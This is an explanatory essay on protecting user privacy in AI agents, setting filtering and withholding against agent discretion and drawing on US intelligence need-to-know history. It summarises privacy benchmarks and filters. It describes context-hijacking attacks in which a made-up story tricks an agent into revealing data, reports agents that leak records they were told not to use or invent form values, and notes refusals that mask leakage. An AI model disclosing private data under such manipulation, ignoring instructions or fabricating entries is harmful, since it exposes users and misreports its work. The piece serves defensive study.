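# Whether to withhold information from AI agents or trust them not to repeat it

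## The two approaches and the terms needed to compare them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, search the web, fill in forms and send messages for someone. This work often requires private information, which the agent may pass to people who should not have it. Designers have two main ways to prevent this. They can withhold the information from the agent, or they can share it and trust the agent to be discreet. Employers face the same choice with human staff, and need-to-know rules for government secrets are a strict form of withholding.

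Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant table for its user, whose files hold a name, a phone number, a nut allergy, a medical diagnosis and a salary. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same case, in which the agent should give out a name or phone number but no health conditions beyond allergies and dietary restrictions. Under withholding, a person or a program goes through the files before the booking begins and gives the agent the name and number, though it may miss the allergy. The agent never receives the diagnosis or the salary, so it cannot reveal them whatever the restaurant asks. Under discretion, the agent reads all five items and decides which to share as it writes to the restaurant. The restaurant receives the same message if the agent chooses correctly, but a mistake may disclose the diagnosis.

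The allergy is the hard case because it is health data and the agent needs it for the task. *What is special category data?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, classes health data as special category data, the legal term for personal information that needs extra protection. The restaurant chain TGI Fridays (2023) lists allergies that guests mention to staff under health data in its privacy notice, and the University of Surrey's *Hospitality, conferences and catering services privacy notice* also puts dietary information in the special category. A filter that removes all medical information would therefore remove the allergy along with the diagnosis, so the agent would book the table without mentioning the allergy, and the meal could be dangerous. Relying on the agent's discretion is also difficult, because both facts may be in the same doctor's letter and the agent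 must copy only the allergy. What the agent should share also depends on the diagnosis. If it were coeliac disease, the restaurant would need to know at least that the user cannot eat gluten.

### What an agent reads and where its output goes

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, describes an agent as a language model in a loop. The model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done. Many actions are calls to tools, which are operations outside the model, such as a calendar search or an email service. To call a tool, the model names it and fills in its arguments, such as a date, a party size and text for a notes field.

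The context is all the text and images the model receives when it produces an output. At the start of the booking, it may hold only the developer's instructions and the user's request. The agent then recalls notes from earlier sessions (its memory), opens the calendar to find a free evening, and retrieves an old email about a favourite restaurant. The software adds each result to the context. If the calendar shows a hospital appointment on Thursday, the appointment is now in the context too, although nobody chose to put it there. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, notes more generally that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will access. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that a file, unlike a database, usually carries no access rules of its own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open.

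The assistant can reveal information outside its final reply to the user. It also writes messages to the restaurant, fills in web forms, composes tool calls and search queries, sends requests to other agents, and stores notes for later. A search for restaurants suited to people with a certain illness gives the search company a strong hint of the diagnosis before the agent has contacted any restaurant. A stored note can appear in a later session, possibly to a different user. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that many interfaces show only the final reply or a short summary of each action. The user may then never see what a tool call contained. Disclosure means that information reaches a recipient who should not have it, through any of these routes and whether the agent states it, implies it or leaves it recoverable from the output.

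### Withholding, discretion and output checks

Withholding keeps information out of the agent's context. A developer can do this with access permissions, by deleting passages before the model reads them, or with a filter like the one in *AirGapAgent*, where a separate model selects the relevant data before the agent talks to anyone. The protection does not depend on the agent's behaviour, since the agent cannot repeat what it has not read. The agent may still guess, though. Bagdasarian and colleagues note, for example, that a model can work out a withheld name from an email address. Withholding also requires predicting what information the task will need.

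Discretion is the agent's own judgment about what information in its context to disclose, to whom and when. It can also involve choosing what to say instead. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has a second-round job interview and wants the agent to ask their current supervisor for time off. The agent can omit the reason, make it more general, or replace it with another plausible one, but the message still has to secure the time off. The researchers argue that users can't sort the information for the agent beforehand, because they overshare and disagree about what is private. The agent has less room with the allergy, because "dietary requirements" reveals less than "nut allergy" but is of little use to the kitchen.

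An output check is a separate step that inspects or edits what the agent is about to send. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that fill in web forms. It examines every field immediately before submission and removes content the user did not authorize, so the restaurant does not receive the diagnosis even if the agent has read it and typed it into the form. Designers can combine such a check with either approach. The check follows a rule if it is a program that compares the message with a fixed list of permitted items, but it has to use judgment if it is a second language model that reads the message.

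An instruction such as "do not open the medical folder" relies on discretion, although it resembles withholding. The folder remains a reachable source, meaning one the agent can technically open, with or without authorization. The diagnosis stays out of the context only if the agent obeys. To withhold the folder, the developer would have to remove the agent's access permission, so that an attempt to open it fails.

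Cheong and colleagues tested how reliable such obedience is. Their agents handled job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms. Each form required an item that was missing from the materials the user had authorized but present in more sensitive records the agent could access. The wording of the forms also encouraged extra detail. When the researchers stated the restriction explicitly, agents still disclosed something unauthorized in 77% of the tasks they completed, and task success fell to 30%. Unlike a typical restaurant's booking page, these forms were designed to draw out unauthorized information. Part of the fall in success may also come from the scoring, which counted a task as failed if the agent obeyed and left a required field blank. Still, the agents had access to the sensitive records throughout, even when instructed not to disclose them.

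### Which flows are appropriate

To call something a disclosure, one needs a standard for who should have what. Most research on agents takes it from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of the social setting it belongs to, such as health care, education or family life. Five parameters describe a flow, and in the restaurant booking they take these values:

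| Parameter | Value in the booking |
|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, acting for the user |
| Recipient | The restaurant |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The user |
| Information type | A nut allergy |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | In confidence, for preparing the meal |

A change in any one value can make the flow inappropriate. The recipient might be the user's employer instead of the restaurant. The subject might be a dinner guest who told the user about the allergy privately. The restaurant might sell the information to an insurer, which breaks the transmission principle even though the assistant's message is unchanged. A change can also make an inappropriate flow appropriate. A restaurant has no need to know the user's salary, but Nissenbaum notes that building owners expect tenants to provide details of their finances, and sees no loss of privacy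 in it.

This is why a list of "sensitive" items is not enough to determine what an agent may send. Bagdasarian and colleagues had a language model label 26 kinds of personal information as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each of eight tasks, and checked the labels by hand. Six kinds, including home address and social security number, were inappropriate in every task. The other twenty were appropriate in some tasks and inappropriate in others.

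Nissenbaum holds that a description with fewer than five values is ambiguous, though researchers may fix some of them in a narrow setting. *Position* (2025), a review of how language-model research applies the theory, found that most of the studies it covered specified all five. Fixing a value can still affect what a study tests. Bagdasarian and colleagues set the transmission principle to "per request", so their agent shares an item only when the other party asks for it and never has to volunteer the allergy to a restaurant that forgot to ask.

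The norms are open to dispute. *It Takes Two* (2026), a paper on training models to respect contextual integrity, uses a hotel booking in which the agent may share the wish for an ocean-view suite but not a document number or a chat with a doctor. Few people would argue about the doctor, but the document number is less clear, since many hotels ask for a passport at check-in. One label in *AirGapAgent* allowed a job applicant's holiday preferences to go to a recruiter, on the grounds that employers need certainty when they schedule shifts. Disclosure rates depend on decisions like these, and those in *AirGapAgent* depend on 208 of them, one for each kind of information in each task.

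Data minimization, which people often confuse with contextual integrity, means giving a system only the information its task requires. The ICO quotes Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The booking involves two flows, from the user's files to the assistant and from the assistant to the restaurant. Applying data minimization to the assistant restricts the first flow by withholding information the assistant does not need. Contextual integrity applies to both flows but does not favour less information for its own sake; Nissenbaum expressly rejects equating privacy with minimization. Under contextual integrity, an assistant that also arranges the user's doctor's appointments may properly know the diagnosis, provided it does not tell the restaurant.

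Regulators still have reason to care about the first flow. The risks listed in the ICO's 2026 report on agentic AI include agents that process more personal information than their instructions require and systems connected to databases they do not need. But the word "adequate" in the legal text also sets a minimum. A name and phone number without the allergy meet the requirement that data be limited, but they are not adequate for booking this user a meal.

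### Task success and disclosure rate

Experiments on agents usually report task success, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, and the disclosure rate, the share in which it discloses something it should not. Neither means much alone, because an agent that knows nothing has a disclosure rate of zero but can't book a table. If an agent instead pastes the user's whole profile into every message, it can book the table but discloses the user's diagnosis every time.

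Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, define both quantities exactly. Each of their test scenarios has a set of items that the agent's output must include, V_share, and a set that it must leave out, V_leak. Two scores describe an output:

- u = 1 if the output contains every item in V_share, and 0 otherwise;
- ℓ = 1 if the output contains any item in V_leak, and 0 otherwise.

For the restaurant, V_share contains the name, phone number and allergy, and V_leak contains the diagnosis and salary. A message with only the V_share items scores u = 1 and ℓ = 0, and a message with all five items scores 1 on both. A message with only the name and number scores 0 on both. Refusing to book also scores 0 on both, although only the incomplete message could put the user in hospital.

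Refusals can lower an agent's leakage rate even if the agent is careless with information. Goel and Gurevych ran fifteen agents through 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of them and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%, but GPT-5.4 refused or deflected in 41.9%, against 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers therefore divide the leakage rate L by the share of scenarios the agent attempted, L / (1 − R), where R is the refusal rate. This gives about 32% for GPT-5.4 (18.8 / 0.581) and 14% for Claude Opus 4.7. High task success doesn't show that an agent is careful either. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required items most often, in 96.6% of scenarios, and also leaked most often, in 98.3%. Because the researchers searched for scenarios in which trial agents leaked, these percentages are useful for ranking agents but are a poor measure of how often leaks happen in everyday use.

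An agent that fails its task can also appear to protect privacy. In Cheong and colleagues' job application task, the user's summary lacked an email address, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented one in every run. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but none of their applications was valid. Bagdasarian and colleagues count a refusal or a wrong answer as successful protection. That fairly describes what the other party learned, but their privacy score should be read alongside the utility score. Cheong and colleagues also report a combined figure, policy-compliant success, which counts a task only if the agent completed it and disclosed nothing unauthorized.

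Disclosure rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable. Goel and Gurevych count one leaked item the same as ten. Cheong and colleagues score over-disclosure by averaging the share of sensitive categories the agent disclosed with the same share weighted by sensitivity. If the only sensitive categories were a diagnosis with a weight of 3 and a salary with a weight of 1, an agent that disclosed only the diagnosis would score (1/2 + 3/4) / 2, or 62.5%. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, reports leakage and violation rates separately and uses "conveyance rate" for what other studies call utility. Rates also depend on the number of attempts. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of twelve agents on 936 tasks, running each task five times raised leakage by 4 to 19 percentage points over a single run. A rate from single runs will therefore understate the risk to a user whose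 assistant repeats a task, such as booking a table every week.

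## Need-to-know rules in secret work and what they cost

The US government investigates its staff before trusting them to keep secrets, and it still shows each person only part of what it holds. Official inquiries and former insiders have described the results in detail, including several failures.

### How compartments work

The US classifies information at three levels according to the harm its disclosure would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To read a document in a compartment, a person must pass three separate tests.

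A clearance is an agency's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with information up to a given level. Formal access approval concerns a category of information. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a decision that takes into account the category's own access requirements, the person's eligibility and their official duties. Need-to-know concerns a particular item, which the person must need for their work. *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, contrasts such a requirement with "generalized curiosity".

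A compartment is a body of information open only to a named group, regardless of what other clearances people hold. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes two US forms. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover highly sensitive projects. Both have stricter eligibility standards than other information at the same classification level. If two analysts hold Top Secret clearances, but one is approved only for satellite photographs and the other only for intercepted messages, neither can read the other's material. A general with the same clearance and no approvals can read none of it. Shared computer systems can apply the same rule. In *compartmented mode*, as defined by the telecommunications body ATIS, every user has clearance for the most restricted information on the system, but needs formal approval, a signed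 nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know for whatever they open.

A declassified internal CIA study from 1977 shows how this worked in practice. Each major compartment had a codeword, an oath and its own letters on staff badges. One had so many subcompartments that a person with business in all of them needed half a dozen approvals. Agencies could create compartments without asking anyone, and it was hard to find a person who knew of them all. Some were very large; 86% of CIA employees had approval for communications intelligence. In a compartment that large, need-to-know was the main remaining restriction, but members often assumed that admission gave them a need to know everything in it.

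Need-to-know also depends on individual judgment. *Information Sharing*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, explains that whoever holds classified information must decide whether a colleague needs it before sharing it. The commission found that these decisions followed agency policies or unstated habits that varied widely.

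### What restricting access buys

Restricting access reduces the number of people who could leak. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% if ten people know the secret and about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000) if a thousand do. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but each additional person adds to the risk.

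Need-to-know rules also limit how much any one person can give away, because people can copy only what they can open. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) point out in *Secret Innovation* that past leakers have released large collections of documents without fully understanding the harm they might do. Background investigations help less, because many leakers are not dishonest when they join. According to the Congressional Research Service, there are very few foreign agents who deceive investigators and many more people who take bribes or come to resent a supervisor or a government policy. Careless staff also do serious damage.

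Need-to-know rules also discourage browsing, since curiosity is not a valid reason to open a file. Special markings may add to this effect. The CIA study reports that few employees would have dared to take codeword material home, even among those who took home other classified documents.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the atomic bomb, while a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated out the explosive isotope, uranium-235. Army policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked there, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that this policy left senior staff at Oak Ridge knowing they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, while the workers below them had no idea what they were doing.

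Oak Ridge staff kept measuring the uranium-235 incorrectly despite written instructions, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium nitrate solution, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way. This was dangerous because water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium-235. According to Feynman, a chain reaction may need a hundred times less material in water than it would without water. The radiation from such a reaction can kill people nearby.

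The Army had considered the risk. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so they concluded that the plant was safe. They did not know about the effect of water. The people who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know therefore lacked the crucial fact themselves, and the physicists who understood neutrons had not seen the plant.

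Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, with boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he explained everything. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then made their own calculations and designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. A list of rules might have made the existing tanks and boxes safe, but it would have helped the engineers much less in designing a new plant.

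Feynman's other example is about speed. The Army had sent young men with engineering ability to Los Alamos, where they ran punched-card machines to calculate the energy of the explosion. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over the group, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for him to explain the work in a lecture. The group then completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They worked at night without supervision and invented several of the programs they used.

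These figures are one participant's recollection, and the lecture was not the only change. The group also had a new supervisor, as the previous one had become absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents and had stopped supervising. It also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours, so it solved more problems in total but no single problem faster. Feynman still credits the explanation, saying that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was".

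The Army was right to worry about leaks, however. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos and a friend of Feynman's, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Keeping workers at Oak Ridge ignorant about neutrons did nothing to stop him, because his own job gave him access to those secrets.

### The CIA's critique of its own compartments

The 1977 study traced the problem to Pearl Harbor. In 1941, an agreement between Army and Navy intelligence limited intelligence from intercepted communications to nine named people. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly see the decrypted Japanese messages, and nobody combined the messages with information from other sources. According to the study, arguably every US intelligence failure since then was due in some degree to abuses of compartmentation.

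One reason was that agencies organized compartments by how they had collected the information rather than by subject. Material about a single missile might be spread over several compartments, each with its own approval. People also failed to request things they did not know about. The study gives the example of an analyst with an unconfirmed report of a new missile, which a satellite photograph could confirm. The analyst has to know that such photographs exist and, if the sun's angle makes one inconclusive, that another can be requested for a different time of day. Some analysts never requested photographs that would have helped because they were unfamiliar with them.

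Staff could release part of a compartment's contents by "sanitizing" a document, which meant removing or obscuring whatever made it sensitive. By one estimate, this removed between a quarter and a third of the original information. Some of that loss was unnecessary. The manual for one major compartment dated from 1956, and two experienced analysts said that under deadline pressure they quickly cut everything that looked sensitive, without specific criteria.

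Restrictions could also weaken security. Some employees collected clearances as status symbols, and some ambitious analysts treated exclusion as a challenge and used personal contacts to get around it. One set of Navy compartments gave the CIA too few places for the analysts who needed them, so managers rotated people through, briefing and debriefing each one, and more people learned the secrets than the limit was supposed to allow. The paper concludes that the psychological side effects of compartments probably reduced security on balance, although it acknowledges that codewords had a deterrent effect.

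The study's survey was more favourable. Of 163 employees who responded, 73% said they had not been denied codeword information, and the authors' overall impression was that compartments were not a serious problem for the CIA. The problems came up mainly in interviews with people who worked closely with the compartments. The survey probably missed some of the harm, because employees could not report being denied information they never knew existed.

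### The inquiries into September 11 and Iraqi weapons

The 9/11 Commission found similar problems a generation later. *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, a section of its report, describes several ways information failed to reach people. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but someone had to ask for it and nobody did. In other cases, an agency distributed information only within a compartment or refused a request for it. Psychologists have found related failures in experiments on groups whose members each hold different facts.

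The commission objected mainly that need-to-know relies on the assumption that officials can predict who will need a piece of information. The Army made this assumption about Oak Ridge. It is even less realistic in counterterrorism, where a visa application may mean nothing until an analyst compares it with a flight manifest. The commission also blamed incentives, because officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It proposed that agencies separate the content of each report from the sources and methods behind it. Many people could then read the content, and anyone who needed more could request it through a system that recorded who had seen what.

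The errors about Iraq show that this separation can cause trouble. Before the 2003 invasion, US agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report, found that analysts often could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from several sources or from one source repeating himself. Jehl (2004), in *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures*, reported that an internal CIA review had found some single sources described in more than one way, so that an analyst might think a second person had confirmed the story. Analysts also generally did not know that many of the defectors had links to exile groups campaigning for an invasion.

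How confident an analyst should be depends on the number of independent sources. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a weapons site exists or does not, and that a source is four times as likely to report the site if it exists. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. Three reports from one person repeating the same story leave them at 4 to 1, so an analyst who mistakes that person for three people will be far too confident. Giving each source a code that stays the same from one report to the next would let the analyst avoid this mistake without learning the source's name, though it would not have revealed the exiles' motives.

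An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the single-source error directly to compartmentation and need-to-know. According to Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee found that restrictions had in several cases kept essential information from analysts, including information about the reliability of two main sources on alleged mobile weapons laboratories. In another conclusion, reproduced by OnTheIssues, the committee accused the CIA of failing to share information about its sources with analysts "who have a need to know", which would mean that officials were withholding more than the rule required.

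The WMD Commission blamed secrecy less. It found that the main problem in Iraq was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". The clearest example was the case of a man code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons facilities. CIA operations officers told the agency's analysts that he might be unreliable, but the analysts continued to believe him. More information would probably have helped in some cases, but these analysts already had the warning.

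### The case for restricting access

After 2001, Congress and two presidents pushed agencies to share more. A 2004 law made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring the widest access to intelligence that security allowed, and a later directive gave agencies a "responsibility to provide" what they collected. In 2010, WikiLeaks began to publish large numbers of classified US documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report, a single soldier in Iraq had reportedly downloaded many thousands of State Department cables. The State Department had made its cables available on a network that units in the field could use and that had 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users. It has since stopped doing so.

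The disclosures do not prove that wider sharing was a mistake. Most of the leaked messages did not come from intelligence agencies, and Defense Department officials told the Senate that much of the data had few access controls or none. According to media accounts cited in the report, government systems already had features that could block or record large downloads, but nobody had turned them on. A soldier might have needed some of the cables without needing to copy thousands of them. Still, the network gave one person access to far more than any single job required, and narrower access would have limited what he could leak.

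Sharing also had uneven benefits. The Congressional Research Service links it to successes such as the 2009 arrest of Najibullah Zazi before he could bomb the New York subway. But on Christmas Day that year, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb on a flight to Detroit, although his father had warned US embassy officers that he might have become radicalized. Some analysts could not open all the relevant reports. Others, at the centre created to combine such reports, failed to connect the ones they had, and several said they struggled to search so much material alongside their daily work.

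Sims and Gallucci (2010) argue that sharing can make this kind of failure more likely, because it takes time and each additional report makes the important one harder to find. They would rather get a warning quickly to whoever has to act on it. An airline ticket agent who knows that a father is worried about his son can respond when the son pays cash and has no luggage, whereas an analyst in Washington may connect the same facts only after the flight has left. Their proposal still involves sharing, since someone must realize in advance that the ticket agent needs the warning.

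The WMD Commission also said that limiting access is often the right decision, but that the agency that collected the information should not be the one to decide, because such agencies tend to undervalue sharing. For the most sensitive material, it suggested a catalogue like a library's. An analyst would see a brief summary of a restricted collection and could ask a named contact for access. The commission noted that in some cases even the summary would reveal too much.

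Joseph and Poznansky make a different argument, that secrecy inside an agency can help risky research get started. Their mathematical model has a researcher with a controversial idea and a manager who must approve its use. A pilot study has a political cost k, and deploying the result has a further cost c. Whoever authorizes a step bears its full cost, while the other person bears only a fraction x. Let λ be the chance that the pilot gives a result good enough for the manager to deploy, and B the expected benefit in that case. If both people have the same costs, and the manager would not deploy the idea untested, then:

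- in an open agency, the manager approves a pilot only if λ is at least k / (B − c);
- in a secretive one, the researcher will run it without asking if λ is greater than k / (B − xc).

The researcher's threshold is lower because the manager will bear most of the cost of deployment. With B = 10, c = 6, k = 2 and x = 0.5, the manager requires a 50% chance of success and the researcher only about 29%. An idea with a 40% chance gets its pilot study only if the researcher can keep it secret. The political scientists apply the model to the CORONA reconnaissance satellite, but also to MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. The same secrecy can therefore protect very bad ideas. In this model the subordinate withholds information from the manager, which is the reverse of most need-to-know rules. The equivalent for an AI agent would be hiding its actions from its user, and withholding information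 from the agent doesn't achieve that.

### What carries over to AI agents

The difficulty at Oak Ridge also applies to AI agents. Whoever decides what an agent may see has to understand both the information and the task, and often understands only one. Filtering medical data out of a restaurant booking is the same kind of mistake the Army made, because the rule looks safe to someone who has not thought about allergies. A program that sanitizes information can also delete much more than the secret if it is set to err on the side of caution, as a cautious analyst with a deadline might.

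The catalogue could also work for agents. A booking assistant might see an entry for a restricted file that contains a dietary requirement, and then ask the user about the requirement without seeing the diagnosis. The entry has to be worded carefully, since "cancer clinic letters, restricted" gives away most of what the restriction protects.

The Los Alamos example applies only partly to AI agents. Feynman's group learned from the lecture that they were helping to fight a war, which excited them, and that a higher pressure meant a larger release of energy. An agent probably does not need the excitement, but it may well need to know what its numbers mean to notice that a result looks wrong.

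Some drawbacks of need-to-know are smaller with software. An analyst who leaves a compartment still remembers its contents, so rotating people through the Navy's compartments defeated the purpose. A developer can give an agent a secret for one task, delete the context and start the next task with a fresh copy that has never seen it. This works only if the agent has not saved the secret in its notes or sent it to another system. Developers can also test an agent in thousands of invented situations before trusting it with real data, whereas an agency has to judge a person mainly from their past. But the results are useful only if the tests resemble the agent's later work, and running each test once can miss leaks that appear when the agent repeats the task.

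Other protections are weaker for agents. The threat of prison presumably stops some employees from leaking. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, although they may be able to charge the person who misuses it. In any case, the disclosures that researchers have recorded in agents look more like carelessness than betrayal. When a form had fields for unnecessary information, agents often filled them in from records they had been told not to use.

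Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so the risk of leaks doesn't grow with the number of readers in the same way. Suppose again that each of a thousand employees has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking. There is a 63% chance that at least one will leak, but it is very unlikely that more than a handful will. Now suppose a thousand copies of one model do the same work, with a 0.1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it disclose secrets in response to a certain request, and that every copy receives that request. The expected number of leaks is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of a thousand. Real copies behave less uniformly because they read different material and their outputs vary randomly. But an attacker who finds a request that works on one copy can try it on all the others the same day. Giving each copy only the secrets its task requires would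 limit what the attacker gets from each.

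## How information is kept out of an agent's context

Giving an agent only what its task requires means sorting the user's information before the agent sees it. Access permissions can do some of this sorting, but they usually apply to whole files, so researchers have built filters that sort smaller pieces. AirGapAgent selects the facts that suit a task, MINIM selects parts of a computer screen, and a rule for assistants with long-term memory selects items according to who is in the conversation.

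### Filtering by task

Bagdasarian and colleagues designed AirGapAgent to resist context hijacking, in which an outsider lies about the situation to obtain private information. This can work because what an agent should share depends on the situation. In their example, a restaurant taking a booking tells the agent that aliens have invaded and will attack unless it reveals the user's age. An agent that believes the story concludes that sharing the age is appropriate.

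AirGapAgent uses two language models. One of them, the minimizer, receives the user's request and the user's data, which consists of labelled entries such as a phone number or a list of allergies. For each entry, it decides whether the user should reveal it in this task and writes a short reason. It then passes on only the approved entries. The other model talks to the restaurant and never receives the rest. If t is the task, U the user's data and q the outsider's question, then:

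- the minimizer M produces the approved data, U_min = M(t, U);
- the conversational model works out its answer from q, t and U_min.

The first line does not include the question q, so nothing the restaurant writes can change what the minimizer approves. A convincing lie can still extract anything in U_min, but nothing outside it.

An honest outsider sometimes needs more than the minimizer approved. A doctor, for example, may ask about habits that the user's request did not mention. The agent can then pass the question to the user, who may approve that one item. But the user then has to tell honest requests from dishonest ones, which people already get wrong when they fall for phishing emails.

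The researchers tested the design in 2024 on invented user profiles. They asked the agent for one item at a time, either plainly or with a misleading story that a language model had written. The table shows how often the agent protected the item when the request was inappropriate.

| Model | No filter, plain question | No filter, manipulative question | Filter, manipulative question |
|---|---|---|---|
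| Gemini Ultra | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 31% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 35% | 91% |

The filter also removed some information the task needed. With plain questions, the Gemini Ultra agent correctly answered 98.9% of appropriate requests without the filter and 88.7% with it. Gemini Ultra had some advantage over the other models because it had also generated the appropriateness labels.

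The minimizer also shared information it should have withheld. In a harder version of the test, it passed on the user's weekly exercise hours in 60% of the cases where the task did not call for them, and the user's name in 37%. When the researchers described only the general area, such as "recommendations", instead of the specific task, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7% to 50%. A request such as "sort out this evening" would give such a filter very little information about the task.

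These models are now several generations old, and each attacker could ask only one question. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) later used 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance, some aimed at private data and others at manipulating the assistant's actions. An outside agent exchanged many messages with the user's assistant, and its attacks resembled normal business questions. Without protection, the privacy attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5, a newer model.

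Abdelnabi and colleagues also object that AirGapAgent can only share an item or withhold it, since an assistant often needs private data in a less exact form. Their filter can replace a home address with "departing from the Paris area", or an exact age with "adult". A language model writes the filter's rules in advance by comparing normal conversations with hostile ones. A second filter turns each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as room type and price per night, and an ordinary program checks every value. Text that fits none of the fields, such as a story about aliens, never reaches the assistant.

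Together, the two filters reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 to 10%, and the assistant completed its tasks at least as well as before. But the second filter needs a fixed vocabulary for each type of business, so it would not suit an agent that has to read ordinary web pages. The first filter can remove too much detail. In one of the researchers' examples, it reduces a list of medications to "has a food allergy", which is too vague for a kitchen.

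### Filtering what a computer-using agent sees

An agent that operates a computer has to see the screen, which usually shows much more than the task requires. Suppose a user asks for help replying to an email while a notification on the screen shows a login code. Many agents work from the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. It lists every button, heading and piece of text. If the agent's language model runs on a company's servers, the software often sends the whole tree there, including the login code.

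Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, place a filter on the user's own device. A small model reads the task and the tree and gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. Sensitivity, s, measures how harmful it would be to reveal the element, regardless of the task. Necessity, n, measures how much the current task needs it. A fixed rule then determines what the remote model receives:

- if n is below 1, the filter removes the element;
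- if n is at least 1 and s is at least 5, the filter keeps the element but replaces its content with a placeholder;
- if n is at least 1 and s is below 5, the filter leaves the element unchanged.

The login code is sensitive and not needed for the email, so the filter removes it. If the task were to log in, the remote model would see that a code existed but not what it was.

The ideal objective would be to send as little inappropriate information as possible while keeping task success above a chosen level. Nobody can calculate this directly, because it would require knowing which information is inappropriate in every case. Yu and colleagues instead labelled the elements with both scores and trained the model to predict them. For each element, the training objective adds the error in sensitivity to a weighted error in necessity:

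|s − ŝ| + w · |n − n̂|, where w = 1 + (s/10) · (1 − n/10)

Here ŝ and n̂ are the model's predictions. For a login code that the task does not need, s = 10 and n = 0, so w = 2 and a mistake about necessity counts double. For a harmless decoration, s = 0 and w = 1. This weighting trains the model especially to avoid overrating the necessity of sensitive elements that the task does not need.

The researchers tested the filter, MINIM, on 662 pairs of a screen and a task, taken from a shopping site, Reddit and Gmail, with invented codes, passwords and notifications added. They measured leakage as the total sensitive content left visible that the task did not need. MINIM leaked 10.1% as much as the full screen would have. It kept about 12% of all elements, including 94.9% of those critical to the task and 99.3% of the critical buttons, fields and other controls. General language models given the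 same scoring instructions kept slightly more of the critical elements but leaked 19% to 31% as much as the full screen. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, leaked the most.

A simpler filter that ranked elements only by necessity and kept the top 20% leaked 20.3%, compared with 10.10% for MINIM. The researchers credit the improvement to using both scores, but when they showed the remote model everything that MINIM would have masked, leakage rose only to 10.14%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing more of the irrelevant elements. The leakage measure can't show the full benefit of masking, because it counts only irrelevant content and masking applies to content that the filter considers relevant.

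The preservation figures have a similar weakness because they count a masked element as preserved. If the task is to read out a login code, the code would count as preserved even if the remote model received only a placeholder. The researchers also did not measure whether agents completed their tasks with the filtered screens. In a restaurant booking, a name or phone number would have a sensitivity of 7 under the scoring guide, and the rule would mask both. The agent could still fill in the form if software on the user's device put the real values back. Restoring the values would not help with the allergy, because the agent must know about it to choose a suitable restaurant.

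MINIM also examines one screen at a time. It does not limit what a remote model could piece together over a long session, and it is not designed to withstand web pages that try to manipulate the agent.

### Filtering by audience

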